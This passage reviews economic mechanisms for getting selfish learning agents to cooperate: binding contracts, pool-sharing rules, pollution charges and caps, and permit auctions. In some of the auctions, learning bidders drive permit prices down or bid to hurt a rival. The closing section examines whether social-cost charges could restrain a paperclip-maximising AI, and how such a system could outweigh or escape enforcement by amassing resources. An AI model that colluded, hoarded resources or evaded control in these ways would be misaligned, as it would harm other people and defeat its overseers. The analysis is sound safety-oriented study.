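Agents can stop making voluntary payments at any time. A harvester that maximizes only its own reward may promise to pay another agent for cleaning the river, but it has no reason to pay once the river is clean. A cleaner that expects this won't start. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents agree on binding payments before the game begins.

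Their contract sets a transfer between the agents for every state and joint action, plus an optional payment on signing. The transfers always add up to zero. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, each agent can still act as it likes, but the contract changes its reward. Willis and colleagues give two reasons why one might prefer these contracts to ones that prescribe actions. An agent that signs a contract prescribing actions may have to decide what it would accept for every joint action in every state. It would also never agree to clean a river without getting something in return.

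In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose a contract requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 1.5. If one player defects and the other cooperates, each gets −1.5. Cooperating is then better by 0.5 whatever the other player does. Both players accept the contract because with it they cooperate and get −1 each, and without it they would defect and get −2 each.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts can lead agents to maximise total welfare in every Markov game in which they observe the full state, provided they can choose from a wide enough range of contracts with large enough transfers. The result holds for every equilibrium in which no agent relies on a threat that it would not want to carry out.

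Each of the other agents will veto a contract that gives it less than it would get without one, so the proposer can get at most the highest possible total welfare minus what the others would get without a contract. The proposer gets exactly this much from a contract that punishes every departure from the best joint policy and charges the others the right amount for signing. It has no reason to offer anything else, so the agents follow the best joint policy.

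The proof also shows that the proposer can keep all the gains from a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer can add a signing payment of 1 to itself, so that it gets 0 and the other player gets −2, the same as without a contract. In the example of the 100 commuters, one commuter can propose a heavy fine for driving and a signing payment of 91 from each of the others. Everyone then walks and the air is clean, but the other 99 each end with 1 − 91 = −90, the same as if everyone had driven, while the proposer ends with 9,010.

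Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair and suggest limiting transfers, which may reduce total welfare. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve the problem. An agent that expects another proposal later may behave badly in the meantime to improve its payoff from rejecting that proposal, and maximum welfare is then no longer guaranteed.

The veto prevents free riding, which worried both Coase and his critics. When commuters try to raise money to keep one driver off the road, each hopes that the rest will pay. Under this protocol, a single refusal cancels the contract for everyone, so no agent can stay out and still benefit. But one agent that keeps refusing or misjudges the contract can also block an agreement among all the others.

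The experiments used groups of two, four and eight PPO agents, and each game's contract had one adjustable number. In Harvest, an agent that took an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby paid a fine of up to 10, shared among the other agents. In Clean Up, the other agents paid an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed. In a traffic game, an ambulance was stuck behind slower cars. Each step of delay carried a penalty of 100 for the ambulance and only 1 for each car, so the ambulance could gain by paying the cars to hold back.

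In the harder games, agents had difficulty learning to play and to bargain at the same time, so Christoffersen and colleagues split the training. For the first nine tenths, they imposed contracts at random so that the agents learned how to behave under each one. They then froze that behaviour while the agents learned which contracts to propose and accept.

Agents trained this way did at least as well as a central controller in nearly all versions of Harvest, Clean Up and the traffic game, and often much better. They can outperform the controller because it has to search a huge number of joint actions. Agents that could only make gifts did worse. In Harvest with two agents, selfish agents without contracts did best, probably because the map was large enough for them to keep out of each other's way.

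The results are weaker evidence on whether agents could find such a contract for themselves. The researchers wrote the solution to Harvest into the contract, as a fine for taking apples where few are left, and the agents only had to choose the amount. Christoffersen and colleagues agree that hand-written contracts will not scale to situations where the source of the harm is less obvious.

### Dividing the proceeds of a shared pool

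A planner can also influence selfish agents by setting what they get back from a common pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates 50 individuals linked in a network. Each individual is the centre of a pool that it shares with its neighbours, so the pools overlap. Cooperators contribute to every pool they belong to, and defectors contribute nothing. The contributions grow by 50 percent, up to a limit, and a planner divides the result among the pool's members.

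Each individual compares its gains with a random neighbour's and tends to copy the neighbour if the neighbour did better, rather than learning by reinforcement. Individuals also use up resources at every step, and anyone with too little left cannot contribute.

Two simple rules for dividing a pool both fail. In a five-member pool that stays below its limit, a contribution of 1 becomes 1.5. If the planner divides the pool equally, the contributor gets back only 0.3. Under this rule, cooperation and everyone's resources fell to almost zero. If the planner divides the pool in proportion to contributions, the contributor gets the full 1.5, but defectors receive nothing, run out of resources and can never cooperate again. Cooperation settled at about half the population, and the Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality, reached about 0.65.

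A penalty can therefore be too harsh even when it gives the right incentive, because an agent that has lost everything can't respond to it. The fines and taxes in the other methods carry the same risk if agents need resources to act.

Oin and colleagues trained a planner by reinforcement learning to maximise the population's average resources. On networks with a few highly connected members, the planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 percent after 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Training failed in all eight attempts without guidance, but succeeded in seven of another eight in which the planner began by imitating three hand-written rules, including one that shifted between equal and proportional division.

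The researchers then looked for a simpler rule that imitated the planner's decisions. When the person at the centre of a pool has few links, the rule sometimes leaves much of the pool with that person. When the central person has a moderate number of links, the rule mostly rewards contributions but shares more equally if resources are scarce. For the best-connected people, it shares more equally if resources are plentiful.

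The simple rule proved more reliable than the planner that inspired it. On new networks and over 20,000 steps, the planner's results got worse in two of the four kinds of network, while the rule kept cooperation high in all four. Gini coefficients under the rule were close to those of a population in which everyone cooperates and shares equally. This is encouraging because a simple rule is easier to explain to the people it charges. However, the simulated individuals only copy their neighbours, and real participants might learn to exploit a published rule, for example by adding or dropping links.

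### A price on pollution

The refinery example of Ng and colleagues makes it possible to compare charging for harm with limiting it directly. Two refineries each produce up to 100 million litres of fuel a day and earn $0.20 a litre before any charge. A refinery that produces *y* million litres emits

$$s_i(y) = m_i\left(888 + 200y - 12y^2 + 0.2y^3\right)$$

tons of greenhouse gases, where *m* is 1 for the first refinery and 2 for the second, which is half as efficient. Each ton does $190 of harm.

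If pollution is free, both refineries run at full capacity. They emit 100,888 and 201,776 tons, or 302,664 in total. They earn $40 million a day and do about $57.5 million of harm.

Now suppose the refineries have to pay $190 for every ton. Each will expand until the last million litres emits so much that the charge uses up the $200,000 it earns. That happens at about 1,053 tons per extra million litres:

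$$m_i\left(0.6y^2 - 24y + 200\right) = \frac{200{,}000}{190}$$

The first refinery then produces 62.7 million litres and emits 15,523 tons, and the second produces 50.7 million litres and emits 12,517 tons. Together they emit about 28,040 tons. Ng and colleagues report 28,682, which does not match their formula. After paying the charge, the first refinery keeps about $9.6 million and the second about $7.8 million.

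Instead of setting a price, a regulator can fix the quantity. Ng and colleagues consider a cap of 15,000 tons a day, for which the regulator sells 15,000 permits. The permits allow the most fuel when 9,000 go to the first refinery and 6,000 to the second (selling them in lots of 3,000). The table compares this division with the other two cases:

| | Fuel (million litres) | Emissions (tons) | Profit before charges ($ million) | Harm ($ million) | Profit minus harm ($ million) |
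|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 200 | 302,664 | 40.0 | 57.5 | −17.5 |
| $190 a ton | 113.4 | 28,040 | 22.7 | 5.3 | 17.4 |
| Cap of 15,000 tons | 97.4 | 15,000 | 19.5 | 2.9 | 16.6 |

If $190 is the right figure for the harm, the charge gives the best result and the cap is slightly too strict. The cap falls short by less than a million dollars a day, which is small next to the $35 million gained by either policy. A cap is attractive because the regulator doesn't have to know the $190 figure, though it does have to choose a sensible limit. In theory, trading then shows what a ton of pollution is worth to those who want to emit it.

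### Bidders that learn

Ng and colleagues sell the permits in five lots of 3,000, one after another. The higher bidder wins each lot and pays the lower bid, which is the pivot payment for a single item. If each refinery simply bids the extra profit that the next lot would bring, the auction goes as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Lot | First refinery's bid | Second refinery's bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
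| 1 | 8.4 | 6.1 | First refinery pays 6.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.1 | Second refinery pays 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | Second refinery pays 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | First refinery pays 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | First refinery pays 0.9 |

The first refinery's bid drops sharply after it wins the first lot, because its first 3,000 permits let it produce 42 million litres and the next 3,000 would add only 8 million. The refineries end up with the best division of permits, but they pay about $11.2 million, or nearly $750 a permit. They overpay because each bids as if no more lots were coming. The first refinery, for instance, would have done better to let its rival win the first lot and then buy the second cheaply.

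A fairer benchmark is a single sale of all five lots, with honest bids and pivot payments. Without the first refinery, the second could use all 15,000 permits and earn about $2.1 million more than it does with 6,000, so the first would pay that amount. The second would likewise pay $1.4 million. The average price would be about $235 per permit.

Ng and colleagues then replaced the simple bidders with the two Q-learners described earlier, which saw only how many permits each refinery had won so far. Besides separate and joint profit, they tried a reward that counted the rival's profit as a loss:

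| What each bidder maximised | Average price of a permit |
|---|---|
| Its own profit | about $100 |
| The two refineries' joint profit | $0 |
| Its own profit minus its rival's | about $550 |

The bidders rewarded for joint profit learned to take turns. Both bid zero for the first lot, and the auction picked a winner at random. The loser won the second lot, again at a price of zero. The second refinery then won the third lot and the first refinery won the last two, which gave them the best division of permits. They never communicated, and each followed the other's progress only through the permits it held.

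This shows that learners can coordinate on such a scheme without exchanging messages. But the reward gave the two bidders a common interest, as if one company owned both refineries, so the result doesn't show that selfish rivals will collude.

The $100 price is more worrying in that respect, because those bidders had separate interests and still paid less than half the benchmark. But collusion need not be the cause here either. The winner pays the loser's bid, so a refinery that expects to lose the auction for a lot gains nothing by bidding higher unless it outbids the winner. Learners therefore have little reason to keep the price up. All the runs used the same random seed, so the exact prices may not be typical.

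Rivalry between the refineries raised permit prices and reduced fuel output. In one recorded auction, the first refinery won all five lots for $10.85 million, and the second produced no fuel. The first refinery bid $1.9 million for the third lot, although those permits earned it $1.0 million, because its reward counted its rival's gains as losses and a lower bid would have let the rival gain more than $4 million. The 15,000 permits yielded 62 million litres of fuel, compared with 97 million when the bidders paid nothing.

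The cap held in every case, as long as the refineries obeyed their permits, but the price no longer showed what the permits were worth. Each refinery would have earned over a million dollars a day more with all the permits, yet a regulator who saw a price of zero might conclude that nobody wanted to pollute more and that the cap could be tightened at no cost. A price of $550 would have been equally misleading, because much of it reflected what the bidders would pay to hurt each other. Even an accurate price would have shown only what one refinery's permits were worth to the other, since the people who breathe the air did not bid and were protected by the cap alone.

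Bidders cannot collude to lower a fixed charge of $190, but a fixed charge does not guarantee any particular level of emissions. A regulator who fears collusion more than setting the wrong limit should therefore rely on the cap and distrust the auction price.

Ng and colleagues also describe a payment rule that they say is collusion-proof, unlike the pivot payment. When an agent reports its values, the mechanism calculates how the report changes each other agent's expected total earnings. The reporting agent collects any gain from the others and compensates them for any loss. An honest agent's expected total therefore stays the same whatever the others report, even if they collude. The payments also add up to zero, so no money leaves the group. However, whoever runs the mechanism must estimate every agent's values too, whereas with pivot payments only the agents need to do so.

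### The paperclip maximiser

Ng and colleagues apply their charges to a well-known thought experiment in AI safety, in which people ask a very capable AI system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system pursues this goal so relentlessly that it turns all available resources into paperclips, with disastrous results for everyone else. They argue that charging for social cost could stop it, even if nobody corrects its goal. The argument has four premises:

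1. The system shares its world with other powerful agents, and its most harmful actions conflict with theirs. Steel that goes into paperclips can't also go into hospitals, so a mechanism can choose between the two.
2. Each additional paperclip brings the system less reward than the last, and the system cannot tamper with its own reward.
3. The more paperclips it makes, the more the other agents stand to gain by stopping it.
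4. Everyone has to submit their values to a mechanism that picks the outcome with the highest total and charges pivot payments.

At some point, the others' combined gain from stopping production will exceed the system's gain from continuing. The mechanism will then choose to stop.

The second premise is doubtful, since a system that maximizes paperclips might value the billionth as much as the first. The conclusion can hold without it. Suppose every batch of paperclips is worth 10 to the system, and successive batches cost everyone else 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The mechanism allows five batches and refuses the sixth because it would cost others more than 10, even though the system values it as much as the first.

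The size of the system's reward matters more. If each batch were worth 1,000 to the system and costs kept rising at the same rate, the mechanism would allow 500 batches. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 100 doesn't change its preferences, but here it lets the agent run a hundred times as many batches. The payments limit how much the system claims a batch is worth only if paying them reduces its reward, for example because money spent on charges can't buy steel. They might have little effect on a system that already owned most of the steel.

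Ng and colleagues recognise part of this problem, saying that the argument needs a more or less level playing field, on which each agent has to take the others' welfare into account. If a single superintelligent system's welfare outweighs that of everyone else combined, production will stop only when the system wants it to. The mechanism would still be working as designed, because it would be picking the outcome with the highest total value.

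Competition that starts out fair may also not stay fair, because an agent that wins resources early can use them to win more, a pattern known as the Matthew effect. Ng and colleagues suggest that further measures will probably be necessary, such as allocating some resources partly by lottery. They present social charges as a complement to giving each AI system suitable goals, and think no single control is likely to be sufficient.

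The fourth premise is the hardest to meet. Someone has to make the agents take part, measure what they do and collect what they owe. The operator of an online marketplace can do this because it can shut out a trader that refuses to pay. Ng and colleagues concede that the mechanism would not work on powerful general AI systems operating outside such platforms.

The other methods also depend on enforcement, but it is built into their simulations. LOPT deducts the tax before an agent receives its reward. A contract in *Get It in Writing* changes the reward directly, so agents cannot break it. Outside a simulation, a refinery could under-report its emissions, and a company could refuse to pay its AI system's fines. An authority could use inspections and courts against an ordinary company, but these would be much less effective against an AI system powerful enough to turn the world's resources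 into paperclips.
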